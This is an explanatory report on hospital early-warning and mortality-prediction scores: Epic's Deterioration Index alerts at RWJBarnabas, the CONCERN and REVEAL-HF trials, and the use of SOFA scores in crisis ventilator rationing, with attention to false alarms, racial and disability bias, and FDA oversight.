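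According to *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026), the software sends no alert for patients who are already in intensive care or are receiving only comfort care. To limit repeat messages, it also sends no alert if the patient has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

This arrangement makes the index harder to evaluate later. A rapid response call is one of the events the index predicts, and a red alert can prompt that call. Some alerts would then look correct only because the team responded to them, which is a mild case of a self-fulfilling prediction.

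### False alarms and late warnings

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined seven studies of the index and found an average AUROC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 that Epic reports. AUROCs at individual sites ranged from 0.63 to 0.85.

Simpler scores can do as well or better. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six warning scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven Yale New Haven system campuses in Connecticut and Rhode Island. It counted a death on the ward or a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours as deterioration. The table shows each score's AUROC and how long before the event it typically gave a high-risk warning.

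| Score | Type | AUROC | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | Machine learning | 0.895 | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | Simple points | 0.831 | 6 hours |
| NEWS | Simple points | 0.829 | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | Commercial AI | 0.828 | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Commercial AI | 0.808 | 1 hour |
| MEWS | Simple points | 0.757 | 5 hours |

NEWS, which a nurse can work out without a computer, ranked patients better than Epic's index and gave an earlier warning. In the median warning times, patients whose score never reached the threshold are counted as having no warning. The high-risk threshold for Epic's index was 54 in this comparison. New Jersey uses a higher threshold, so its alerts would come no earlier for the same patients.

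Lowering the threshold to 41 gave a median of 31 hours' warning, but deterioration followed only 6.3% of scores at or above 41, compared with 14.5% at 54. A hospital that wants time to act therefore has to accept many more false alarms.

Byrd and colleagues found even more false alarms, partly because they allowed only 12 hours for the patient to deteriorate. At a threshold of about 64, patients deteriorated after 8.2% of high scores. Only 10.8% of the scores recorded in the 12 hours before a patient deteriorated were above the threshold. The index produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can account for dozens of false alarms. A rapid response team that ignores repeats would therefore see fewer false alarms than these figures suggest.

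The index was better at predicting death than other kinds of deterioration. Its AUROC for death stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 from 3 to 72 hours ahead. For intensive care transfers, it fell from 0.78 to 0.68 over the same range. Transfers may be harder to predict because they depend partly on doctors' judgment and whether beds are free.

Errors also varied between groups. Compared with white patients, the index caught a 36% smaller share of the American Indian and Alaska Native patients who deteriorated, and a 21% larger share of the Black patients who did. The 36% figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 33 patients who deteriorated. The index also caught a 44% smaller share of patients under 60 than of older patients, but its alerts for younger patients were more often correct. That could happen if the index adds points for age, because a younger patient would then have to be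 sicker to reach the same score.

### Did the alerts reduce deaths in New Jersey?

The study reports an 18% reduction in the odds of death after adjusting for differences in patients' risk. Odds are the number of deaths divided by the number of survivors, so the drop in deaths is smaller than the 18% that Pennic's headline implies. Cutting the odds by 18% would lower a 23.1% death rate to about 19.8%, a drop of about 3.3 percentage points, or 14%. The unadjusted drop was 4.5 points, apparently because the later patients were somewhat less sick to begin with.

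RWJBarnabas made several other changes at the same time as the alerts, and adjustment can't remove their effects. It trained staff and raised awareness of deterioration, and its researchers credit the combination of these with the alerts. The study's senior author, Stephen O'Mahony, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm." AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%* adds that the hospital system introduced a sepsis alert and began reviewing patient deaths to learn from them. Becker's notes that it was still moving its hospitals to Epic's record system in 2024, the year the alerts went live everywhere.

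RWJBarnabas introduced the alerts at one hospital first, then three more, then the rest, so the hospitals still waiting could have served as a comparison group. If deaths fell at each hospital soon after its alerts began, but not at those still waiting, the alerts would be a more likely cause than a general trend.

The study followed only patients who reached the high-risk level, which could also have affected the result. Suppose 1,000 patients reach a score of 60 in the first period and 231 of them die. After training, nurses measure vital signs more often, and the software detects brief rises to 60 in 200 more patients, 4 of whom die. The death rate falls from 23.1% to 19.6% (235 of 1,200), although no lives have been saved. Following only these patients could also raise the death rate. If staff treat patients earlier, some will never reach 60, and those who do will be the sickest.

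Counting deaths among all inpatients would avoid this problem. In 2024, Becker's reported that inpatient mortality had fallen by 15% in the six months after the systemwide launch, which the hospitals estimated as about 100 fewer deaths. The hospitals had not yet tested this early figure for statistical significance, and it also lacks a comparison group.

The study also counted only deaths in the hospital. If earlier visits led more dying patients to choose hospice care elsewhere, the death rate it measured would fall even if nobody lived longer.

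The alerts created more work. Rapid response teams saw high-risk patients in 37.5% of stays, up from 25.3%, which is about 12 extra calls for every 100 patients. Transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly. If the extra calls alone accounted for the adjusted drop in deaths, the teams would have prevented one death for roughly every four extra calls, a remarkable success rate. Some of the benefit may have come from earlier visits to patients the teams would have seen anyway, or from the other changes.

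Byrd and colleagues reviewed the records of patients who had deteriorated at hospitals where staff couldn't see the index. They judged 23 of 43 events clearly not preventable and another 16 unlikely to have been preventable. Most of these events were probably not deaths, so we can't use the review to estimate how many deaths an alert could prevent. But it suggests that noticing deterioration sooner often won't stop it.

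### Patients just above and below the threshold at Stanford

A Stanford team tested the same index with regression discontinuity, the method Kaiser used to evaluate its follow-up calls. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) covered four general medical units where a score of 65 triggered an alert. The patient's nurse and doctor were then supposed to meet, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider what to do, but they didn't have to give any particular treatment.

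The main analysis covered 963 patients with scores within 7 points of the threshold. The alert reduced the share who needed a rapid response call or intensive care, or whose heart or breathing stopped, by 10.4 percentage points. The plausible range was wide (0.8 to 20.1 points) and included zero when the team compared patients more than 9 points from the threshold. There was no similar jump at 65 in data from before the launch, which makes it more likely that the alert caused the difference.

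The estimated effect on deaths was close to zero, a reduction of 0.4 percentage points. But the range went from a 6.4-point reduction to a 5.6-point increase, so the study could easily have missed a benefit as large as New Jersey's, and could also have missed a serious harm.

Stanford counted fewer rapid response calls as a success because the patient's own nurse and doctor were supposed to deal with the problem first. The New Jersey hospitals aimed for more calls, since their alert went straight to the rapid response team. The number of calls doesn't measure whether patients were better off, because a hospital could reduce calls by treating patients early or by failing to ask for help when patients need it.

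The score keeps changing, so the Stanford researchers used each patient's highest score. This is a weakness because an alert could affect which patients were included near the threshold, for example if an alert at 65 led to treatment that stopped the score from rising to 75. The researchers found no sign of scores bunching near the threshold and expected any such bias to make the benefit look smaller.

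### A trial based on nurses' records

The best evidence that a warning system can save lives comes from a different model, CONCERN, which uses nurses' behavior instead of relying mainly on patients' vital signs. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient may check on them more often, even before anything measurable has changed. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that the model uses the frequency and timing of these checks to produce a risk score every hour. The whole care team can then see that a nurse may be worried.

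Researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems to use CONCERN or continue with usual care, and followed about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Clinician reports that 0.55% of patients died in the hospital in units using CONCERN, compared with 0.95% in units with usual care, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Because both groups of units treated patients over the same period, a general improvement in care is a less likely explanation for the difference than it was in New Jersey.

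Columbia DBMI's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, a page by the team behind the model, reports a 35.6% reduction in the risk of death. The unadjusted death rates differ by 42%, so some of that gap may reflect differences between the two groups. Chance differences are harder to avoid with 74 units than with 60,000 individually assigned patients, because patients in a unit share staff and routines.

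Stays were also 11.2% shorter, but patients in the CONCERN units had a 24.9% higher risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had listed fewer such transfers among its goals. The extra transfers may explain how the system saved lives, if patients reached intensive care while treatment could still help. But they also use scarce beds, so a hospital with a full intensive care unit might not get the same result.

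The trial doesn't show that Epic's index works, because the two models use different information. CONCERN could also miss patients in danger on a short-staffed ward, because nurses with too many patients may record fewer assessments.

### A mortality forecast that changed nothing

Telling doctors a patient's risk doesn't always help. The REVEAL-HF trial randomly assigned 3,124 people hospitalized with heart failure to two groups. The electronic health record showed clinicians an estimate of the patient's chance of dying within a year for one group but not the other.

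A summary by 2 Minute Medicine reports no significant difference in prescriptions, implanted defibrillators or referrals to palliative care, which focuses on comfort and quality of life. Within a year, 27.1% of patients in the alert group and 26.1% in the other group had died, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The summary also gives 30-day readmission rates of 38.9% and 39.3%, which are so high that they probably include deaths. They show no benefit from the alerts whether or not deaths are included.

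Clinicians had little confidence in the forecasts. When asked whether they agreed with the estimate, 63.6% were "not sure" and 29.3% thought it seemed appropriate. Clinicians typically saw only five forecasts over the year.

Their doubts may have been justified. The model's AUROC was 0.74, and about 94% of patients had a predicted risk below 30%. If the summary's risk groups are correct, the average predicted risk would be only 21% even if every patient were at the top of their group's range, yet 26% to 27% of patients died. Doctors who trusted the predictions could have underestimated their patients' risk of dying.

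The New Jersey alerts also differ in how staff can respond to them. A red alert goes to a team whose job is to visit patients in danger, and the team can act within minutes. A one-year forecast may not point to any treatment the doctor wasn't already considering. REVEAL-HF didn't test this explanation, but a hospital that plans to display a risk score should at least decide beforehand who will respond and how.

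### Prompting talks about end-of-life wishes

Sometimes the right response to a high risk of death is for doctors to ask the patient what matters most to them, who should make decisions if they no longer can, and whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator. Without that conversation, a patient may spend their last days in intensive care when they would have preferred to go home.

A randomized trial at the University of Pennsylvania sent cancer clinicians weekly lists of patients with a high predicted risk of death, along with text reminders. Conversations with high-risk patients became several times more common. This is a better result than REVEAL-HF's, perhaps because clinicians were asked to do something specific. But the number of conversations doesn't measure whether patients understood their options or got the care they wanted.

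Hospitals can combine such conversations with emergency alerts. AHRQ PSNet describes a program called AAM in which remote nurses review each alert and contact the rapid response nurse if necessary. The program aims to prevent deterioration, match care to the patient's goals, or both. Having both aims makes sense because an alert may concern a patient who wants every possible treatment or one who has already decided against intensive care.

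Epic also sells an End-of-Life Care Index. Patel and colleagues combined three studies of it and found an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with the 0.89 that Epic reports. One of the three studies covered inpatients with cancer at Northwestern University and found an AUROC of 0.71.

The largest study covered 215,731 people aged 65 or older, 2.7% of whom died. The table shows the study's results applied to 10,000 such people at two possible thresholds.

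| | Threshold of 15 | Threshold of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | About 1,280 | About 280 |
| Flagged and died | About 154 | About 62 |
| Flagged and survived | About 1,130 | About 220 |
| Died without a flag | About 116 | About 208 |

Even at the higher threshold, almost four in five flagged people survived. This may be acceptable if the flag is used to start a conversation, since an older person can benefit from talking about their wishes years before they die, though a busy clinic might struggle to hold 1,280 good conversations. Using the flag as a reason to withhold treatment would be dangerous, because most of the people it identified would live.

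A prompt could also unintentionally limit a patient's treatment. A doctor who sees a high predicted risk may describe an operation less hopefully or suggest comfort care sooner, which could make the forecast self-fulfilling. The doctor can reduce this risk by presenting all the reasonable treatments and asking about the patient's wishes before discussing limits on care. Hospitals could also check whether flagged patients get different treatments from unflagged patients with similar illnesses and wishes.

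As with readmission scores, the harm from unequal errors depends on what the alert leads to. If the alerts missed more deaths in one racial group, fewer of that group's dying patients would get a chance to plan their care. False alarms could lead doctors to press patients to accept less treatment. A hospital therefore needs to compare both the number of conversations and the treatments that follow them across racial groups.

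### When warning software counts as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as medical devices. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts certain tools that support a health professional's decisions. Among other conditions, the professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

An early warning score may have trouble meeting that condition. The New Jersey messages give the main reason for each alert, but a team hurrying to a patient has little time to work out how 31 inputs produced the score. The index is also proprietary, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients at Risk Earlier*.

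Edelson and colleagues wrote in October 2024 that the FDA considered AI early warning scores to be medical devices. The FDA had then cleared only two, eCART and the Rothman Index. Epic's index was the most widely available AI warning score but had not had a formal FDA review.

Hospitals were therefore already using the index without FDA clearance, and the end of the federal disclosure rules could widen this gap in oversight. Section 1557 still requires hospitals that use the index to look for discrimination, because age is one of the index's inputs.

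FDA clearance wouldn't show whether a warning system saves lives. The Rothman Index had clearance when Edelson and colleagues tested it, but its median warning time at the high-risk threshold was zero hours. A hospital choosing a system needs to know how early alerts will come on its own wards and whether a team will be free to respond.

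## The SOFA score in plans to ration ventilators

US states' disaster plans, known as crisis standards of care, tell hospitals how to choose between patients when more need life support than they can treat. Under these plans, a high predicted risk of death could leave a patient without a ventilator, a machine that breathes for someone whose lungs are failing, whereas in New Jersey it brings a patient extra help. During the Covid-19 pandemic, most of the plans relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA.

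European intensive-care specialists developed the score at a 1994 meeting in Versailles, according to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*. They wanted a simple way to describe how badly a patient's organs were failing. Doctors give 0 to 4 points for each of six systems: the lungs, circulation, brain, liver, kidneys and blood clotting. The total runs from 0 (normal) to 24. Patients with more organ failure die more often, so researchers later used the total to predict in-hospital mortality.

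### How states turned scores into priorities

*Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* (Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues, 2020) found that only 26 states had public guidance on allocating ventilators, and that the rules differed widely. The table shows three systems that other states and hospitals often copied, as described in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021).

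| Priority | Pennsylvania | New York | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first) | 0–5 | 0–7 | 0–8 |
| 2 | 6–8 | 8–11 | 9–11 |
| 3 | 9–11 | 12 or more | 12–14 |
| 4 | 12 or more | – | 15 or more |

In a severe shortage, only patients with priority 1 would get ventilators. The Pennsylvania and Maryland systems also lowered the priority of some patients with serious chronic illnesses. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied two sets of rules to the same intensive-care patients and found that the sets gave the lowest priority to substantially different people.

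There is little sign that hospitals used these rankings to refuse anyone a ventilator. Penn LDI's *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores* reported in spring 2021 that no hospital had yet had to use its plan. Colorado activated its crisis standards for staffing and ambulances but never for hospitals, according to Colorado Politics (2022).

Six Boston-area hospitals scored their patients in April and May 2020 but had enough beds and ventilators for everyone. Most of the evidence about these plans therefore comes from applying them to past patients who received normal care.

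### One patient's score

A hypothetical 58-year-old woman has severe Covid-19 pneumonia. Her long-standing kidney disease keeps her creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, at about 3.6 mg/dL. Her kidneys are no worse than before she caught the virus.

| System | Finding | Usual points | Without the long-standing kidney disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Low oxygen despite breathing support | 3 | 3 |
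| Circulation | Low blood pressure | 1 | 1 |
| Blood clotting | Slightly low platelet count | 1 | 1 |
| Brain | Fully alert | 0 | 0 |
| Liver | Normal | 0 | 0 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine of 3.6 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 8 | 5 |

With a SOFA score of 8, she has priority 2 in Pennsylvania and New York and would get no ventilator in a severe shortage. With a score of 5, she has priority 1 in both states. In Maryland, either score puts her in the first group.

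The SOFA score uses the current creatinine level and ignores how long it has been high. A patient with chronic kidney disease can therefore get the same 3 points as one whose kidneys failed yesterday, although sudden failure is a much stronger sign that the illness is spreading to other organs. Removing all 3 points from the patient with chronic disease may go too far, since that disease can also make it harder to survive an infection.

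This flaw affects Black Americans more because they have higher rates of chronic kidney disease. In the data that Miller and colleagues used, Black patients had a history of kidney disease in 20.4% of their stays, compared with 11.9% for white patients.

### How much SOFA overstates Black patients' risk

Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues (2021) examined 113,158 patients, 27,644 of them Black, who had sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. SOFA predicted too many deaths among Black patients and too few among white patients. Leaving creatinine out of the score reduced the error. In a simple simulation, SOFA wrongly kept 9.4% of all Black patients, or about 2,600 people, out of the highest priority group. These people made up 81% of the Black patients with lower priority, as Ashana explains in the Penn LDI article.

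Miller and colleagues studied 111,885 intensive-care stays by 95,549 patients at 118 hospitals. Black and white patients had the same median SOFA score, 4, but in the top priority group under Pennsylvania's plan, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of white patients. Black patients had 9% lower odds of death than white patients with the same kidney score, which fits the creatinine explanation. But they had 9% higher odds of death than white patients with the same blood-clotting score, and the overall gap persisted after adjustment for age, chronic illness and diagnosis, so creatinine is probably only part of the cause.

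To estimate how many Black patients the rules would disadvantage, the team raised their cutoffs until those who qualified had the same death rate as the white patients who qualified, which took 2 extra points. By that measure, the Pennsylvania rules wrongly lowered the priority of Black patients in 379 stays (2.3%) in a mild shortage and 2,601 (15.6%) in a severe one.

The larger number is probably too high. The published counts show that the 2,601 stays were by Black patients with scores of 6 or 7, of whom 9.4% died, compared with 11.1% of white patients with the same scores. The Black patients were somewhat more likely to survive, but they were still much sicker than the typical patient in the top group. Raising the cutoff by 2 points would make the groups' average death rates match, but would also put some Black patients ahead of white patients with about the same risk. As with readmission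 scores, the size of the bias depends on which measure of fairness researchers choose.

The patients were also in intensive care in 2014 and 2015, before Covid-19, and only 36% of the stays involved a ventilator.

### Why other studies reached different results

*Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* (Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues, 2021) found no racial difference in priority among 1,127 patients at two Miami hospitals. After adjustment, Black patients' scores were 1.00 times those of white patients, with a range of 0.89 to 1.12. But equal scores don't show that the score is accurate for both groups. If Black patients survive more often than white patients with the same score, they should have had better scores. The study didn't compare survival within each priority group, so it doesn't contradict the findings of miscalibration.

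*Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite at the Boston hospitals, where 12 of 79 Black patients (15.2%) fell into the lowest priority group, compared with 34 of 419 other patients (8.1%). The difference was only just statistically significant. The Massachusetts score, which combined SOFA with chronic illness or life expectancy, ranked patients about as well among Black patients (AUROC 0.76) as among white patients (0.78).

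A likely reason for the gap is that Black patients were sicker when they arrived. About 72% of them had Covid-19, compared with 32% of white patients. Correcting the kidney points would not remove this kind of disparity, because the score may accurately predict who is more likely to die.

### What simulated shortages show

*Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) simulated a ventilator shortage using records from 3,707 admissions in which patients needed ventilators at hospitals around Rochester, New York. The simulation had one ventilator for every two patients and assumed that anyone refused a ventilator would die. The table compares each rule with a lottery, under which about 363 of every 1,000 patients survived.

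| Rule | Extra survivors per 1,000 patients | Black patients given a ventilator | White patients given a ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest first, in ten-year bands | 29.1 | 59.8% | 46.6% |
| Colorado 2020 (SOFA, chronic illness and age) | 26.3 | 56.5% | 47.8% |
| Lowest SOFA score first | 16.7 | 51.8% | 49.7% |
| New York | 13.1 | 50.4% | 50.0% |
| Maryland | 8.5 | 50.8% | 50.0% |

New York's rule saved few extra lives because 86% of patients scored 7 or less. These patients all had the same priority, so a lottery decided between most of them. No rule gave Black patients fewer ventilators than white patients, mainly because the Black patients were eight years younger on average and had slightly lower SOFA scores. Whether a plan disadvantages Black patients therefore depends partly on who falls ill locally.

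SOFA may be even less useful among patients who all need life support. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,660 such patients at 22 Midwestern hospitals, none of which ran out of ventilators. At the ten hospitals used for testing, SOFA had an AUROC of 0.54. New York's three bands had an AUROC of 0.51, almost the same as guessing. SOFA overestimated deaths among patients under 40 (13% predicted, 5% actual) and underestimated them among patients over 80 (14% predicted, 31% actual).

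The team then added age to the score:

combined score = SOFA + 0.26 × (age − 18).

A 40-year-old with a SOFA score of 8 gets a combined score of 13.7, while a 75-year-old with a SOFA score of 3 gets 17.8, so the younger patient would go first, whereas New York's bands would put the older patient first. The combined score raised the AUROC to 0.62, which is still poor for a decision about who lives. The combined score also barely reduced the racial error. Among Black patients at the test hospitals, 12.0% of episodes of life support ended in death or hospice care, while SOFA predicted 13.6% and the combined score predicted 13.4%.

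Most of these simulations cover only the first decision, but many plans also let hospitals take a ventilator away from a patient who isn't improving. In *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, 72.8% of patients lost their ventilator to someone else after 48 hours. Racial disparities did not appear to worsen in the simulation, though most patients in it were white or non-Hispanic. In Boston, Black patients typically needed a ventilator for 15 days and white patients for 8, so a rule that requires quick improvement could disadvantage Black patients there.

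Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have built a simulation that includes both decisions, using 2,365 New York City patients and eight sets of rules, which they describe in *Simulating crisis triage*. They plan to publish the results separately. Simulation is especially useful here because, in real rationing, the deaths of patients denied ventilators would make mistaken predictions look correct, much as withdrawing an effective drug can make a model look more accurate.

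### Who should get the ventilator

Ranking patients by predicted survival can save lives. If ten ventilators go to patients with an 80% chance of surviving on one, about eight will live, compared with about four if they go to patients with a 40% chance. A lottery among ten patients from each group would save about six. But these gains depend on telling the two groups apart, which New York's bands could hardly do in the Midwestern hospitals. The calculation also assumes that everyone refused a ventilator will die. If some would survive without one, the hospital should consider how much a ventilator improves each patient's chances, as Kaiser tried to do with follow-up calls.

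Even an accurate ranking can add to existing injustice. If poverty and discrimination have made people sicker, those people will have lower priority because of harm they have already suffered. Some ethicists would therefore reserve a share of ventilators for people from disadvantaged areas and rank patients only within each group. Miller and colleagues point out that similar systems already help allocate donated organs and school vouchers.

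The drawback is that some ventilators would go to people less likely to survive. Moving a ventilator from a patient with an 80% chance of survival to one with a 60% chance results in an average of 0.2 more deaths, and the person who dies may also be poor. Postal codes may also be a poor way to identify who needs the correction. In Boston, patients from the most vulnerable areas did not have significantly worse priority scores, but they were more likely to need a ventilator (60% compared with 45%), which supports giving those areas a larger share of ventilators.

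A lottery gives everyone the same chance of getting a ventilator and doesn't require doctors to judge whose life is worth saving. It makes the most sense for patients whose chances of survival are too similar for a score to distinguish. Using it for everyone ignores useful information. In the Boston simulation, when 30 of 244 patients had to go without ventilators, a lottery led to 23 extra deaths and the priority score led to 8. The lottery didn't consistently help any racial group. First come, first served favors people who can get to a hospital quickly.

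Disability advocates object to scores that count a long-standing condition against a patient when it has little to do with surviving the current illness. The brain part of SOFA, for example, tests eye opening, speech and movement, so a fully alert person who has never been able to speak can get 2 extra points. Advocates also argue that predictions of long-term survival often reflect stereotypes about disabled people's lives.

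Some disabilities reduce a patient's chance of surviving, and ignoring them could lead to more deaths, but that doesn't justify keeping points that make the prediction worse. Removing the speech points and correcting the kidney points each make the score fairer and more accurate. Whether to use age is a harder choice, because age predicts death well but using it gives older people less chance of treatment.

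*Health Professional vs Layperson Values and Preferences on Scarce Resource Allocation* found that both health workers and the public were less willing to lower someone's priority because of a short life expectancy if that person was also disabled, poor or from a minority group.

### Disability complaints and revised plans

In 2020, the federal health department's Office for Civil Rights issued guidance against denying care because of stereotypes or judgments about a person's worth based on disability or age. Disability groups also filed complaints against individual states. In July, for example, the Arizona Center for Disability Law (2020) and others accused Arizona's plan of discriminating by disability, age and race. Several states changed their plans.

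| Date | Place | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Massachusetts | Replaced a score for chronic illness with doctors' estimates of life expectancy |
| June 2020 | Tennessee | Stopped considering long-term survival and required adjustments to SOFA for disabled patients |
| January 2021 | North Carolina, two Texas regional groups and the Indian Health Service | Added protections for older and disabled patients |
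| 2021 | Colorado | Changed SOFA to reduce the racial bias linked to creatinine |
| May 2021 | Arizona | Allowed only short-term survival to count and required adjustments for disabled patients |

Tennessee was the first state to explicitly rule out considering long-term survival, according to The Arc, a disability organization. Bloomberg Law's *Arizona Amends Virus Care Standards to Protect Disabled Patients* (2021) reported that the Arizona agreement was the federal office's tenth on disability discrimination during the pandemic. Massachusetts also limited the SOFA points for people with chronic kidney disease, according to the Network for Public Health Law. This limit would help a patient like the woman in the example without using her race.

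Many states also removed age or gave it less weight. Hermsen and colleagues think this was a mistake. They argue that the federal guidance was not binding, that no court had tested it, and that the law on age discrimination allows age to stand in for something a hospital can't measure directly, such as the chance of survival. Their results and the Rochester simulation suggest that leaving out age would lead to more deaths. A state could include age in a survival estimate without excluding everyone above a certain age.

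### The 2025 version of SOFA

SOFA had its first major update in October 2025. In *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, Ranzani, Singer and colleagues used 3.34 million intensive-care stays in nine countries to revise the thresholds and add modern treatments. The new score had an AUROC of 0.79 for death in intensive care, compared with 0.77 for the old one. These figures cover intensive-care patients in general, so they don't show how well SOFA-2 would work for choosing between patients who all need a ventilator.

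Ellen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, tested SOFA-2 on 64,015 patients at a Boston hospital. They found no significant differences in AUROC between recorded racial and ethnic groups. But the hospital had no record of race or ethnicity for 14.3% of patients, who died about twice as often as patients overall, so the comparison could have missed a disparity. The AUROC fell from 0.85 for patients under 45 to 0.72 for those 75 and older, and the score underestimated deaths in the older group.

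SOFA-2 still uses creatinine to score kidney function, so patients with long-standing kidney disease could lose priority for a ventilator unless a state limits their kidney points, as Massachusetts did.
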